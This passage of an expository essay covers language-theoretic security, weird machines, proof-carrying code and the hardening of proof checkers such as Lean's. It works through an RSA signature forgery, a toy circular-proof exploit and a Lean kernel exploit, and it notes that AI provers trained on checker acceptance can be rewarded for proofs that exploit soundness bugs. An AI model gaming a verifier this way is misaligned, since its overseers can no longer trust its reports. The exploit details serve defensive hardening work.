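# Weird machines, language-theoretic security and the hardening of proof checkers

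## Proof checkers as programs that read untrusted input

A proof checker is a program that reads a formal proof of a stated theorem and either accepts or rejects it. Every step in a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a rule fixed in advance, so checking the proof requires no mathematical judgement. Most proof checkers are part of a proof assistant, a larger program in which people, and now AI systems, write definitions, state theorems and build proofs with much automated help. Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are two of the best-known proof assistants. Mathematicians use them to check whether a long argument is correct, and engineers use them to show that a compiler or a cryptographic library meets its specification.

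A proof assistant contains a parser for mathematical notation, a library loader, procedures for arithmetic and many tactics, which are small programs that search for the next steps of a proof. Designers don't expect all of this code to be free of errors, so they rely on one part, the kernel, to check finished proofs. The kernel has to be correct for users to trust the system's results. A tactic may be badly wrong, but it still has to give the kernel a complete proof, and the kernel rejects the proof if the reasoning fails. The user loses some time, but no false theorem enters the library. Because so much depends on the kernel, designers keep it small enough for a few people to read closely, or to rewrite in another language and compare the answers.

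In Lean and Rocq, the kernel receives a proof term, which is an expression in a typed programming language whose types represent statements. A proof of A→B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f is a proof of A→B and a is a proof of A, then f applied to a is a proof of B, which is modus ponens. A function that takes a proof of A, then a proof of B, and returns the proof of A is a proof of A→(B→A). To check a proof, the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. Other systems, including the HOL family, need not store a term. In these systems a theorem is a value of a protected data type that only the kernel's functions can construct, so, as in Lean and Rocq, the kernel must be trusted but the code that produces proofs need not be.

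All of this holds only if the kernel is correct. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. In the extreme case, the checker accepts a proof of False, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

For most of the history of proof checkers, the people who wrote proofs wanted to know whether their theorems were true, so they had no use for a hole in the kernel. AI provers, by contrast, generate many candidate proofs and keep those that the checker accepts. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, acceptance by the checker can itself be the reward. This is attractive because checking is automatic, takes little compute, and is unaffected by persuasive prose. But neither the search nor the training has a separate measure of truth. A proof that relies on a soundness bug scores as well as a real one, and a false statement can be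 proved only through such a bug. This matters even if nobody intends an attack, so the author of a kernel has reason to treat a proof file much as the author of a web browser treats a page from an unknown server.

### Inputs as languages

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a theory about programs that read untrusted input. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set it out for network software in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (December 2011). They start from the observation that attacks all use crafted input to reliably cause unexpected computation. A program's valid inputs form a set of strings, which computer scientists call a formal language. The recognizer is the part of the program that decides which strings belong to that language, whether or not anyone designed it as a unit. An exploit usually begins with an input that the recognizer should have rejected. The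 paper goes on to make the strong claim that if a system's valid inputs cannot be simply parsed, nobody can secure the system in practice.

"Simply" has a fairly exact meaning here. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the weakest machine that can recognize them. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and no other memory, which is enough for a packet of fixed length but not for brackets that may nest to any depth. Recognizing those requires a machine with a stack. If that machine never has more than one possible move, the language is deterministic context-free, and the data format JSON is almost the standard example. Allowing more than one possible move gives a larger class of languages. Turing machines rank above stack machines, first those with a tape no longer than the input and then those with an unlimited tape.

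| Class of language | Machine it needs | Is membership decidable? | Is equivalence of two grammars decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Deterministic stack machine | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free in general | Nondeterministic stack machine | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Turing machine with a bounded tape | Yes | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Unrestricted Turing machine | No | No |

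A problem is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every case and always stops. At the bottom of the table membership stops being decidable: the machine halts on every string in the language, but on a string outside it the machine may run for ever. A program whose input language lies there cannot tell good input from bad in general, whatever effort its authors put into testing. The question whether two grammars describe the same language becomes undecidable much earlier. Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, put the limit at the deterministic context-free languages and for that reason recommend that no input format go beyond them. (The 2011 article speaks of "unambiguous" grammars, a wider class than the theorem covers.)

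For a rich enough logic, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Checking an existing proof is normally decidable because the checker doesn't have to search for one, although Lean's type theory is in principle an exception. But the language of correct proofs is not context-free. Modus ponens requires the formula on one line to match the left side of an implication on another, and a stack machine cannot in general check whether two arbitrary strings match. So nobody can apply the LangSec advice to correct proofs as it stands.

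It does apply to the syntax of the file. Sassaman and colleagues divide recognition into two checks: whether the input fits the grammar, and whether it then causes a valid step in the machine that represents the protocol's logic. Momot and colleagues treat checksums and digital signatures similarly. They see no gain in writing a signature's arithmetic as grammar rules, so they think the parser should check the format and leave further checks to code that runs afterwards. The machine needed to read a proof file and the computation needed to check its contents can therefore each be simple or complicated.

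### Four rules

The LangSec papers word their advice differently from one to the next, but for present purposes it comes to four rules.

*Full recognition* means that a program accepts or rejects the whole input before it uses any of it. The web page *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* calls this "Full Recognition Before Processing". In a shotgun parser, by contrast, programmers scatter checks through the processing code and hope that one of them catches each bad case. When such a program finds an error late, it has already acted on part of an invalid input, and its state is hard to predict. *LangSec*, a short mission statement, also requires the recognizer to turn accepted input into structured data, and the rest of the program to use only that data, not the raw bytes.

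A *minimal input language* has no more expressive power than the task needs. Sassaman and colleagues derive this idea from the principle of least privilege, arguing that "computational power is privilege" and that a designer should grant as little of it as possible. Their example is the database language SQL, which they say was context-free until recursive queries gave it the power of a general programming language. They recommend defining the small subset of the language that an application uses and generating a parser for that subset. Momot and colleagues give the example of TrueType fonts, which contain small programs for scaling letters. An attacker who had found a memory fault in the font code could use the font's language to manipulate the operating system's memory. Proof formats raise the same issue whenever a checker must run computations specified by the proof.

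The rule of *equivalent recognizers* is that programs reading the same input must accept and interpret it in the same way. Any difference is a parser differential, which an attacker can use to pass one program's test with input that means something else to the next. Sassaman and colleagues describe a web certificate that listed four names: www.badguy.com, two bank addresses and an asterisk. The OpenSSL library returned only www.badguy.com, which was genuine. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site. Android's installer had a similar fault, in which the code that verified a package's signature and the code that unpacked it read different contents from the same archive. Momot and colleagues write that the eventual repair included using one parser for both jobs.

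The remaining rule is to *reject malformed input instead of repairing it*. This contradicts the advice of Jon Postel, an architect of the early internet, to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) proposes "Be definite about what you accept" as a replacement. A program may still tolerate an unknown error code in a fixed-length field, since the value does not affect how the program reads the rest of the message. It should not tolerate a damaged length field, which shifts everything after it. If a program has to support a partner that sends faulty messages, Momot and colleagues would add the faulty form to the specification, where reviewers can judge it, rather than have the code silently correct it.

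Momot and colleagues examined the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016 and estimated that a design avoiding the errors in their taxonomy would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 of the 35 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. The method would not have prevented the other 12 vulnerabilities, mostly because they were in the cryptography or involved concurrency. The estimate of 35 is probably somewhat high, because it was made after the fact by people who advocate the method. They attributed none of the 47 to an input language beyond the deterministic context-free class, although most of the theory concerns that class. In this sample, the gains come from checking input before acting on it and rejecting input that does not conform.

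### Dullien's weird machines

LangSec writers often describe an exploit as a program that runs on a "weird machine" inside its target. Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, complains that they use the term informally and with shifting meanings, and supplies a definition. (He also notes earlier work on weird machines in proof-carrying code, where a program arrives together with a proof that it is safe to run.)

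The definition begins with the machine the programmer meant to build. Dullien models it as a finite-state machine with a start state, a set of possible inputs and outputs, and a rule that fixes the next state and the output for each state and input. A finite model is enough because every real computer has finite memory. Usually nobody has written this machine down, but he argues that without some such reference point, one cannot say what a flaw is.

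The real program emulates the intended machine on a general-purpose processor. Each intended state corresponds to one or more states of the processor, which Dullien calls sane. On the way from one sane state to the next the processor passes through others, and these are harmless if they lead to the intended destination whatever further input arrives and before the program outputs anything. He names them transitory. Every remaining processor state is a weird state:

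Q(cpu) = Q(sane) ∪ Q(transitory) ∪ Q(weird), with no overlap between the three sets.

A program that enters a weird state usually keeps running. Its code now operates on data it was not written to handle, and the input still determines which pieces of code run. The attacker's input thus works as a list of instructions, which are the program's own state changes applied to states they were never meant for. The resulting device is called a weird machine. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, entering a weird state from it, and then programming the weird machine until a security property of the intended machine fails.

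Dullien works this out for a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each a password and a secret, and returns a secret to anyone who sends the matching password. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. Dullien writes the server in two ways and lets the attacker flip one bit of memory anywhere outside the registers. One version keeps the pairs in linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next. The attacker flips a bit to shift one of these addresses by one cell, so the server reads an entry out of step. It reads a secret stored by the attacker as if it were a password and prints the cell beside it. While tidying up, it overwrites the cell that contains the victim's password with a predictable number, 12 in the example. The attacker then sends 12 and gets the victim's secret, although the server has run only its ordinary code since the bit flip.

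The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from end to end. Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives no significant advantage in this version, since an attacker without it could get the same output with at most 10,000 extra steps. Both programs have the same specification and input language. They differ in their data structure, so a simple input format does not by itself determine how much an attacker can do after something goes wrong.

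### Three ways to accept a false statement

The intended machine of a proof checker reads proof steps, keeps a table of the statements proved so far and outputs a verdict. It should guarantee that it accepts only statements that follow from the axioms by the rules, and that no contradiction follows from them. A checker can accept a false statement for three different reasons.

The logic itself may be inconsistent. The classic example is Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic, which Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 to prove a contradiction. A flawless program for Frege's rules would accept a proof of False without ever leaving its intended states, so there is no weird machine in any useful sense. In Dullien's framework, a security property must be true of the intended machine. "Accepts no contradiction" is false of this one, so it is not a security property that the implementation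 could violate, and the repair has to be made in the logic.

A wrong check in the kernel, where the logic is sound but the code applies one of its rules incorrectly, does not create a weird machine by Dullien's definition. The memory is intact, and the verdict is one of the two that the designer planned. The checker has moved from one valid state to another by a transition that the intended machine does not have. In his proof about the array version of the server, Dullien handles such transitions separately from those that lead into weird states.

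*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes a programmer who wrongly believes that the input checks have enforced some constraint, and writes the rest of the program on that belief. This mistake produces states and data flows that an attacker can use as building blocks. A kernel that has accepted a false lemma fits this looser LangSec sense of a weird machine well, because later steps may cite the lemma like any other.

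This boundary is debatable, because Dullien lets whoever specifies the machine define its states. A strict specifier could require every statement in the table to be provable. A table with a false lemma would then match no intended state, and whatever the checker did next would be computation on a weird state in the full sense. This reading is legitimate, but it puts a mistaken comparison in the same class as an overwritten memory cell. The defences against the two have little in common, so it seems better to treat them separately.

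The strict definition clearly applies when a program's state is corrupted. For example, a crafted proof file might make the checker write past the end of a buffer, after which the rest of the file steers a program whose state no longer represents anything. An attacker who can overwrite the verdict may not need any logic at all. A memory-safe programming language prevents most of the usual ways of corrupting the state. Besides programmers' mistakes, the causes Dullien lists are hardware faults and errors introduced into the program during storage or transmission.

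### Signature forgeries as wrong checks

RSA signature verification has failed in the second way, through a wrong check in otherwise correct code, on two well-documented occasions. A signature verifier is much like a proof checker: it reads a certificate from an untrusted source and answers yes or no, and people act on the answer without looking further.

To sign a message, the signer computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the message, puts a prefix in front of it that identifies the hash function, and pads the result to the length of the key:

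00 01 FF FF … FF 00 | prefix | hash

The private key turns this block into the signature. The verifier raises the signature to a public exponent, recovers the block and compares the hash with its own. In August 2006 Daniel Bleichenbacher gave a short talk at the Crypto conference about verifiers that omit one test, and Finney (2006), in *Bleichenbacher's RSA signature forgery based on implementation error*, passed the details on to other implementers. The faulty verifiers removed the padding from the left, read the prefix, learned from it how long the hash was, compared the hash and stopped. They did not check that the block ended there, so they also accepted this:

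00 01 FF … FF 00 | prefix | hash | anything at all

If the public exponent is 3, a forger needs a number whose cube has that shape, and the free space on the right makes one easy to find. Bleichenbacher's example used a key of 3,072 bits. Let D be the 288-bit number formed by the zero byte, the prefix and the hash, let N = 2²⁸⁸ − D, and adjust the message slightly if necessary so that 3 divides N. With the hash 2,072 bits from the right-hand end, the block has the value

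2³⁰⁵⁷ − N·2²⁰⁷² + garbage.

The forged signature is s = 2¹⁰¹⁹ − N·2³⁴/3. Its cube is

s³ = 2³⁰⁵⁷ − N·2²⁰⁷² + N²·2¹⁰⁸⁷/3 − N³·2¹⁰²/27.

The verifier reads only the leading two terms. Since N is at most 2²⁸⁸, the other two together stay below 2¹⁶⁶³, well within the 2,072 bits that the verifier skips. The forgery needs no private key, and Finney remarks that one could calculate everything except the hash with pencil and paper.

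According to Finney, in *Why the exponent 3 error happened*, the mail encryption programs PGP and GnuPG were not vulnerable, because their message format also records the hash function outside the signed block. The verifier therefore knows the correct prefix in advance and can compare prefix and hash with the expected bytes, without parsing the prefix. This is a minimal input language in practice. A grammar also works if it covers the whole block. The grammar that Sassaman and colleagues wrote for their technical report requires the FF bytes to fill exactly the space not taken up by the prefix, the hash and three fixed bytes. The faulty verifiers did not enforce this condition.

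Eight years later, the forgery became possible again. CERT Coordination Center's *Mozilla Network Security Services (NSS) fails to properly verify RSA signatures* (2014) traced the new fault to incorrect parsing of the structure that contains the hash, and warned that attackers might forge the certificates browsers use to identify websites. The prefix follows BER, a general encoding standard that allows a field's length to take up many bytes. Vulnerable programs skipped those bytes, according to Michael Fey of McAfee, quoted in SecurityWeek. A forger could therefore insert garbage again, this time inside the structure instead of after it. Packt's *BERserk attack*, a book section titled with the discoverers' name for the attack, explains that the library did not check that the length was correctly formed, which made Bleichenbacher's method possible. The bug report to Mozilla by briansmith,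 *RSA PKCS#1 signature verification forgery is possible*, describes the parsing as "too-permissive" in its title.

Both forgeries worked because the verifiers checked only part of the signed block but accepted all of it. Neither forgery corrupted the verifier's memory or broke the mathematics of RSA. Comparing the block byte for byte with the expected one would have stopped both. A proof checker can't use this defence, because a theorem has many correct proofs and so there is no single expected input to compare against.

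### A checker that accepts a circle

A toy checker shows how the rules apply to a proof. It reads files of numbered lines, each containing a formula and a reason. The reason is either "axiom" or modus ponens from two other lines. To justify a formula Y by modus ponens, one of the cited lines must contain some formula X and the other must contain X→Y. A line may cite only earlier lines, which prevents circular arguments.

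The checker loads all lines into memory and then goes through them in order. It contains one slip. When it tests whether a cited line is earlier, it uses the cited number modulo 256, the remainder after division by 256, as would happen if the programmer had stored the number in a single byte. When it fetches the line, it uses the full number. Now take any formula F, a contradiction if you like, together with an axiom A, and give the checker this file:

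| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | axiom |
| 2 | F→(A→F) | axiom |
| 3 and 4 | A | axiom, as padding |
| 5 | F | modus ponens from 1 and 260 |
| 6 to 259 | A | axiom, as padding |
| 260 | A→F | modus ponens from 2 and 5 |

The axioms are sound. Line 2 is an instance of the scheme P→(Q→P), which holds for all statements. At line 5 the checker tests that the cited lines, 1 and 260, come earlier. Both pass, because 260 modulo 256 is 4 and both 1 and 4 are less than 5. The checker then fetches lines 1 and 260, finds A and A→F, and accepts F. At line 260 both cited lines really are earlier, and lines 2 and 5 do yield A→F. Lines 5 and 260 therefore depend on each other, but the file passes. The same construction works for any F, so the checker will accept a proof of any statement. In the classification above this is a wrong check, because the logic is consistent and the program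 accessed only memory it was allowed to.

Full recognition helps less here than one might expect, because the checker already reads the complete file before it checks anything, and every line is well formed. The circle depends on this, since a checker that read one line at a time and stored only approved lines would not have found line 260 when it reached line 5. Full recognition would prevent the circle only if the definition of a valid file required every line to cite only lines with smaller numbers, and a recognizer enforced this throughout the file before the modus ponens code fetched anything. Even then, a programmer could make the same mistake in the recognizer, because the rule specifies where the test belongs but doesn't ensure that the test is correct.

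A smaller input language offers more protection. Proofs of this kind never need to cite later lines, but the format allows it. If citations counted backwards instead, line 5 would cite line 1 as "4 back". No positive distance would lead from line 5 to line 260, so an attacker could not write the circular citation. The checker would still have to reject distances that reach back past line 1, because a subtraction that wraps around below zero could reintroduce forward references. A cruder remedy is to limit files to 255 lines, which makes the bug harmless because every line number fits in a byte, but also rules out longer proofs.

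Equivalence of recognizers is the rule that comes closest to describing the fault. The test reads the digits "260" as 4 and the fetch reads them as 260. This is a parser differential within a single program, a case that Momot and colleagues expressly include. The remedy, which resembles Android's, is to convert the digits to a number once and give both pieces of code the result. The rule can also be applied to separate programs. An independently written checker that compares the full number rejects line 5, and the disagreement exposes the bug to people who have read neither program. This works only if somebody runs both checkers and treats a disagreement as a rejection, and if the second checker's author hasn't made the same mistake.

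The reduction modulo 256 is itself a silent repair, because it replaces a number that does not fit in one byte with one that does. If the format allows only one byte for a citation, then 260 is malformed and the checker should reject the file when reading it. If the format allows larger numbers, the checker has to compare 260 itself with 5, and line 5 fails.

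## Proof-carrying code and the first link to weird machines

Operating systems and web browsers often run code written by strangers. An interpreter that checks every memory access makes this safe but slow. A digital signature does not slow the program, but it only identifies the author, who may have made a mistake or may be hostile. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proposed that the author send a formal proof of safety along with the program. The host checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed. The proof checker is therefore a security barrier whose input may come from an attacker.

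### What the host checks

The host first publishes a safety policy, which consists of rules and an interface. The rules give the condition under which each operation is safe. The interface consists of a precondition, which the host guarantees when it starts the program, and a postcondition, which the program must establish before it returns. In Necula's main example, the program is an assembly-language routine that adds up a list of numbers. The precondition is that a certain register holds a list of the right type, and the postcondition is that the register holds an integer. The routine may read a memory address only if the policy's typing rules imply that the address is readable.

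A verification-condition generator turns the machine code and the policy into a single logical formula. It works backwards from the end of the program. VC(i) is the condition that must be true just before instruction i if the rest of the run is to be safe:

| Instruction i | VC(i) |
|---|---|
| Return | The postcondition |
| rd := rs + op | VC(i+1), with rs + op in place of rd |
| rd := memory at rs + n | rs + n is a readable address, and VC(i+1) is true with the contents of that address in place of rd |
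| Skip n instructions if rs = 0 | If rs = 0, then VC(i+n+1); otherwise VC(i+1) |
| Invariant I | I |

A loop would keep this calculation going round for ever. The author therefore has to put an invariant, a condition that is true on every pass, at each point to which the program jumps back, and the generator can then finish in one sweep. The precondition counts as the first invariant. The formula for the whole program requires that, for all register values, each invariant implies the condition of the instruction after it:

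∀ registers. ⋀ (Inv(i) → VC(i+1)), for every invariant point i.

The author proves this formula and attaches the proof. The host runs the generator again on the code it received and checks the proof against the resulting formula, so the author cannot substitute an easier one. Necula writes proofs in LF, a typed language for describing logics, in which checking a proof amounts to checking a type. A simple type checker for LF takes a couple of pages of code.

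This is full recognition before processing, applied to the program's behavior as well as its syntax. It also improves speed. Necula's packet filters, small programs that select network packets, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a standard interpreter.

Necula proves that if a program's verification condition is valid and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, it reads only permitted memory, and the postcondition holds if it terminates. He concludes that tampering with the code or the proof is "either detected or harmless with respect to the safety policy".

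### Deriving the typing rules

Necula's host has to trust the generator and the typing rules as well as the proof checker. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, notes that the generator in one commercial system had 23,000 lines of C, and that a bug in it would make the host check a proof of the wrong formula. Researchers had proved typing rules sound by hand, but some of these proofs covered only simplified versions of the rules in use.

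Appel's foundational version removes both from the trusted part. The host describes its processor in higher-order logic, as a relation (r,m) ↦ (r′,m′) between the registers and memory before an instruction and those after it. If an instruction would break the policy, the relation gives it no successor state. A state is safe if the program can never get stuck from there:

safe(r,m) ≡ ∀r′,m′. (r,m) ↦* (r′,m′) ⇒ ∃r″,m″. (r′,m′) ↦ (r″,m″).

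The typing rules then become lemmas. Under one of Necula's rules, if x is a pointer to a pair of values with types τ₁ and τ₂, then address x holds a value of type τ₁ and address x+1 holds one of type τ₂. Necula's host accepts this rule as given. Appel defines a type as a set of values in memory and derives the rule from that definition. The derivation is sent with the program, so an author can use a type system that isn't built into the host. This takes a great deal of proof work. The proofs ran to about thirty thousand lines by 2001, when records with changeable fields were still an open problem. Klein and Nanz, with colleagues in Munich, instead kept a generator and proved it sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

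*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ, a Java system built on conventional proof-carrying code. The untrusted proof arrives as a list of nodes, each with one of ten types and at most three integers. The checker's 428-line parser reads only the trusted axioms and definitions. This proof format is a minimal input language in the LangSec sense, eight years before the LangSec papers, and its designers accepted somewhat larger proofs to keep it minimal. They made one exception to limit proof size, adding 55 lines for built-in arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, because deriving every sum from axioms would have made the proofs enormous.

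The trusted lines include 1,865 that define the logic, the processor and the meaning of "safe", and 803 that make up the C program that does the checking. Most of what must be trusted is therefore the statement of the theorem, and Appel and colleagues warn that an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem.

### One proof for two programs

Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, starts from this weakness. He considers it a widespread misconception that proof-carrying code guarantees a program's integrity, meaning that the program does what its specification describes and nothing else. He calls two programs proof-aliased if one satisfies a given safety condition exactly when the other does. He gives no worked example, but it is easy to build one from Necula's rules. Suppose the precondition and the postcondition both require register r0 to hold an integer:

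| Honest program | Altered program |
|---|---|
| r0 := r0 + r0 | r3 := r0 + r0 |
| return | r0 := r0 + r0 |
| | return |

For the original program, the generator starts with the condition "r0 is an integer" and replaces r0 with r0 + r0. The formula to prove is that if r0 is an integer, so is r0 + r0. The altered program has one more instruction, so the generator must also replace r3 with r0 + r0. Because r3 does not occur in the condition, this leaves the formula unchanged, and the same proof works for both programs.

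The additional instruction may be harmless, but it leaves twice the caller's number in r3. If the host then starts another program without clearing r3, that program can read the value. The host can prevent this by adding r3 = 0 to both the precondition and the postcondition. The unaltered program still passes, but the altered one now requires a proof that r0 + r0 = 0, which does not follow from the precondition.

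An attacker can then set r3 back to 0 just before the return, and the program passes again. The policy constrains the state at chosen points and the memory accesses between them. It leaves everything else unconstrained, even the running time, because Necula's theorem covers the final state only if the program stops. For the packet filters, he allowed only forward jumps, so every filter must stop. Restricting the input language in this way rules out one type of unwanted computation.

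In the foundational version, the statement to be proved includes the program's instructions as a list of numbers, so the host would notice if somebody altered the code and kept the old proof. But the attacker can write a new proof for the altered program, because the policy allows the added instruction. Proof aliasing is therefore a symptom of a policy that permits more than the host wants.

### Four routes of attack

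Vanegue describes attacks through the policy, the memory model, the machine abstraction and the formal system. He warns most strongly against policies that let a program write code as data and then execute it. Necula's generator treats the program as a fixed list of instructions, so a write into that list would undermine the proof. Appel's processor model fetches instructions from memory, so a safety proof for a program that rewrites itself must also cover the rewritten code. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felten, 2001) discusses policies, including how to ensure that a specification is consistent and how to reason about whether the host meets its obligations under the specification.

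A memory model may omit operations that the real machine performs. Vanegue's example is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, whose model at the time could not express a conversion between a 31-bit field and a 32-bit integer. Whether such a gap helps an attacker depends on whether the host accepts code that uses the missing operations. Appel treats every unspecified instruction as illegal, which inconveniences compiler writers but does not weaken safety. This is the LangSec rule of rejecting malformed input, applied to machine instructions. This rule doesn't help if the model describes an operation wrongly.

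The machine abstraction leaves out processor details to make proofs manageable. Vanegue models the consequences with a "weird control-flow graph". An ordinary control-flow graph has a node for each block of instructions that should run together, and edges for the jumps between blocks. He adds nodes for partial blocks, which contain some of a block's instructions in their original order. A jump into the middle of a block runs only its end, and an exception may stop a block before it finishes. On some processors, status flags determine whether instructions in the middle run. A weird execution passes from an ordinary block into a partial one, and the conditions that the proof established for the full block may then be false.

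This failure differs from proof aliasing. In proof aliasing, the altered program above follows its ordinary control flow throughout, and the proof describes it correctly. In the weird graph, the program may be unaltered, but the processor takes a path outside the model. Necula's soundness theorem rules that out for his abstract machine, so an attacker needs either a real processor that behaves differently from that machine or a host that enters the program at the wrong place.

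The argument about the formal system is weaker. Ordinary logic allows a proof to use an assumption several times or not at all, and Vanegue thinks that attackers can exploit this to perform additional operations. But using an assumption twice in a proof does not make the processor execute anything twice. The logic has no way to count operations, and this matters only if the host wants to limit them.

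### An ideal that is too strict

Vanegue's ideal system allows exactly one program for each safety proof, so, as he acknowledges, two programs that behave identically would still need different proofs. A milder version would let programs that differ only in register names share a proof, but not programs that perform independent steps in a different order. Necula regarded the flexibility that this ideal would remove as an advantage. He observed that correctly reordering instructions and reassigning registers leaves the safety condition unchanged, and suggested this as a simple test of whether a compiler does them correctly. A more basic objection to the ideal is that a host publishes a policy so that it can accept programs it has never seen. If only one program could satisfy the policy, the host could keep a copy of that program instead.

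Vanegue suggests linear logic for a more practical system. In linear logic, a proof must use each assumption exactly once. If assumptions stood for stored values, the checker would reject the altered program because nothing uses the value in r3. It would also reject the original program, which uses r0 twice to double it, unless the logic had a rule for copying. Vanegue recognizes a similar difficulty with programs that store results for repeated use. In 2014, he knew of no complete theory or implementation of linear proof-carrying code.

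He also recommends combining proof-carrying code with cryptographic signatures. A signature would stop a third party from altering the program on its way to the host, but it would not stop the program's author from inserting the additional work before signing. Proof-carrying code is designed for hosts that do not trust the author.

Much of the theory is unfinished. Vanegue says that a complete definition of weird machines is still to come. In his view, it should use stack machines to model return addresses, and transducers (state machines with output) to model attacks that first extract information and then use it. Dullien credits him with the idea of duelling transducers, but the 2014 paper contains only the proposal. The paper also has a mistake in its measure of an attacker's progress, the distance from the current state to the desired one. This distance should shrink to zero, but Vanegue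 defines it as the number of values on which the two states agree, which grows as they get closer.

### In the checked program or in the checker

Vanegue's weird machine runs inside a program that the host has checked and then started. The checker may be sound and still accept such a program because the policy requires too little, in which case the fix is to strengthen the policy. If the checker itself contains a weird machine, a crafted proof could make it accept a program that violates even a carefully written policy. Only this second danger carries over directly to mathematics, because nobody executes a proof of a theorem after checking it, so superfluous steps in it do no harm. The mathematical counterpart of a weak policy is a theorem whose formal statement does not express what its author meant.

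*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) offers a definition that helps to separate the two cases. It replaces the machine in the programmer's head with a program V in a high-level source language, which a compiler translates into a low-level program V↓. The attacker supplies a context A, such as input or other code that runs with V↓. A is an exploit if no context in the source language could make V behave in a corresponding way, and the weird machine of V is the set of behaviours that exploits produce.

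In one example, the source language has only natural numbers and V prints the number it receives. The compiled version stores numbers as integers, so an attacker can pass it −5 and make it print −5. The weird machine is the set of negative numbers. Adding a test that prints nothing for a negative input still leaves one weird behaviour, because the source program always prints something. Printing 0 instead leaves none. By this definition, silently repairing the input is secure and rejecting it is not, the reverse of the LangSec advice. The conflict disappears if the source language includes rejection as a possible outcome.

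If the host can compare the altered program only with its policy, the program has no exploits under the definition, since the policy permits everything the program does. Paykin and colleagues accept this type of limit. For example, a program designed to store passwords in plain text is insecure but need not have any exploits in their sense.

A faulty proof checker fits the definition much better. Let V be an ideal checker for a fixed statement, the context be the proof file, and the behaviour be the verdict. If the real checker accepts a file for an unprovable statement, that file is an exploit, because no file could make the ideal checker accept. The definition therefore covers the wrong checks that Dullien's leaves out, a difference that Paykin and colleagues point out. A bogus proof of a provable statement does not count, since a correct proof would produce the same verdict from the ideal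 checker. Running out of memory does count if the ideal checker has unlimited memory and the real one reports an error, even though the user is told nothing false.

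## A malformed number in Lean, and why its checkers moved to a text format

In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a Lean file that seemed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The theorem is true, but the file derived it from a contradiction and could have derived any other statement in the same way. Two programs that recheck finished Lean proofs, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the file, but a third, Comparator, rejected it. All three use Lean's own kernel, but Comparator sends the proof to the kernel by a different route.

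### Why Lean proofs need a second check

The tactics and commands in a Lean source file are metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and build declarations (definitions and theorems). Lean stores these declarations in a table called the environment and treats everything there as already checked by the kernel. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, showed that a short metaprogram could write a "proof" of False into this table without sending it to the kernel. Later theorems could then cite the entry, and the command that lists a theorem's axioms reported none.

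Mario Carneiro, author of the independent checker lean4lean, did not count this as a soundness bug, because the false theorem had bypassed the kernel. But he thought it extremely risky to run a large untrusted program and a small trusted one in the same address space. He proposed treating a proof assistant as a "proof compiler" whose output a separate program checks. In the same thread, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, planned for the developers to start with a small program that loads compiled files and sends their declarations through the kernel, then add a reader for a text format, and later update a checker written in Rust.

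The program lean4checker does the first of these jobs. It runs none of the file's metaprograms and catches Limperg's theorem, but it doesn't check which theorem a file proves. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a file that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The file passes lean4checker, and Lean displays the statement as 1 + 0 = 0. Rute worried about provers trained by reinforcement learning. One from DeepSeek had already triggered a bug in ordinary tactics that made Lean skip the kernel check for a theorem, and lean4checker would not have detected that the theorem was missing. Rute asked Lean's developers for an official tool to compare an untrusted proof with a trusted statement.

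An unofficial one, SafeVerify, existed. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it takes two compiled files, one with the trusted statements and one with the submitted proofs. It replays both through the kernel, then checks that the names and types agree and that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. A marketplace for theorem bounties relied on it, and the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a benchmark for AI provers, used it for some submissions.

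### A number that is neither large nor small

Lean's kernel compares natural numbers with ordinary machine arithmetic instead of logical rules, which is much faster. The arithmetic code is written for whole numbers from zero upwards, and legitimate Lean code cannot build a natural number with any other value. But Lean's "unsafe" features, meant for low-level programming, can relabel one type of data as another. Hanson relabelled a negative integer as a natural number and used a metaprogram to put it into a definition marked as safe. If the definition had been written the normal way, the kernel would never have received the malformed number.

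Call the malformed number b, and let M = 2⁶³ − 1. The kernel evaluated two comparisons:

- b ≤ M: false
- M < b: false

Exactly one of these must be true for natural numbers, so the two answers together give a contradiction. The list of axioms for the resulting "proof" contained only one of the standard three. When Jason Rute asked whether the proof was valid, Hanson compared it to MissingNo, a glitch creature that early Pokémon games display when they read invalid data.

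Lean's comparison code is correct for every natural number, whereas the toy checker accepted the circular proof because its code applied a wrong test to valid data. Since b corresponds to nothing in the intended machine, Lean's kernel was in a weird state in Dullien's strict sense, although the attacker had not overwritten any memory.

### Compiled files as memory images

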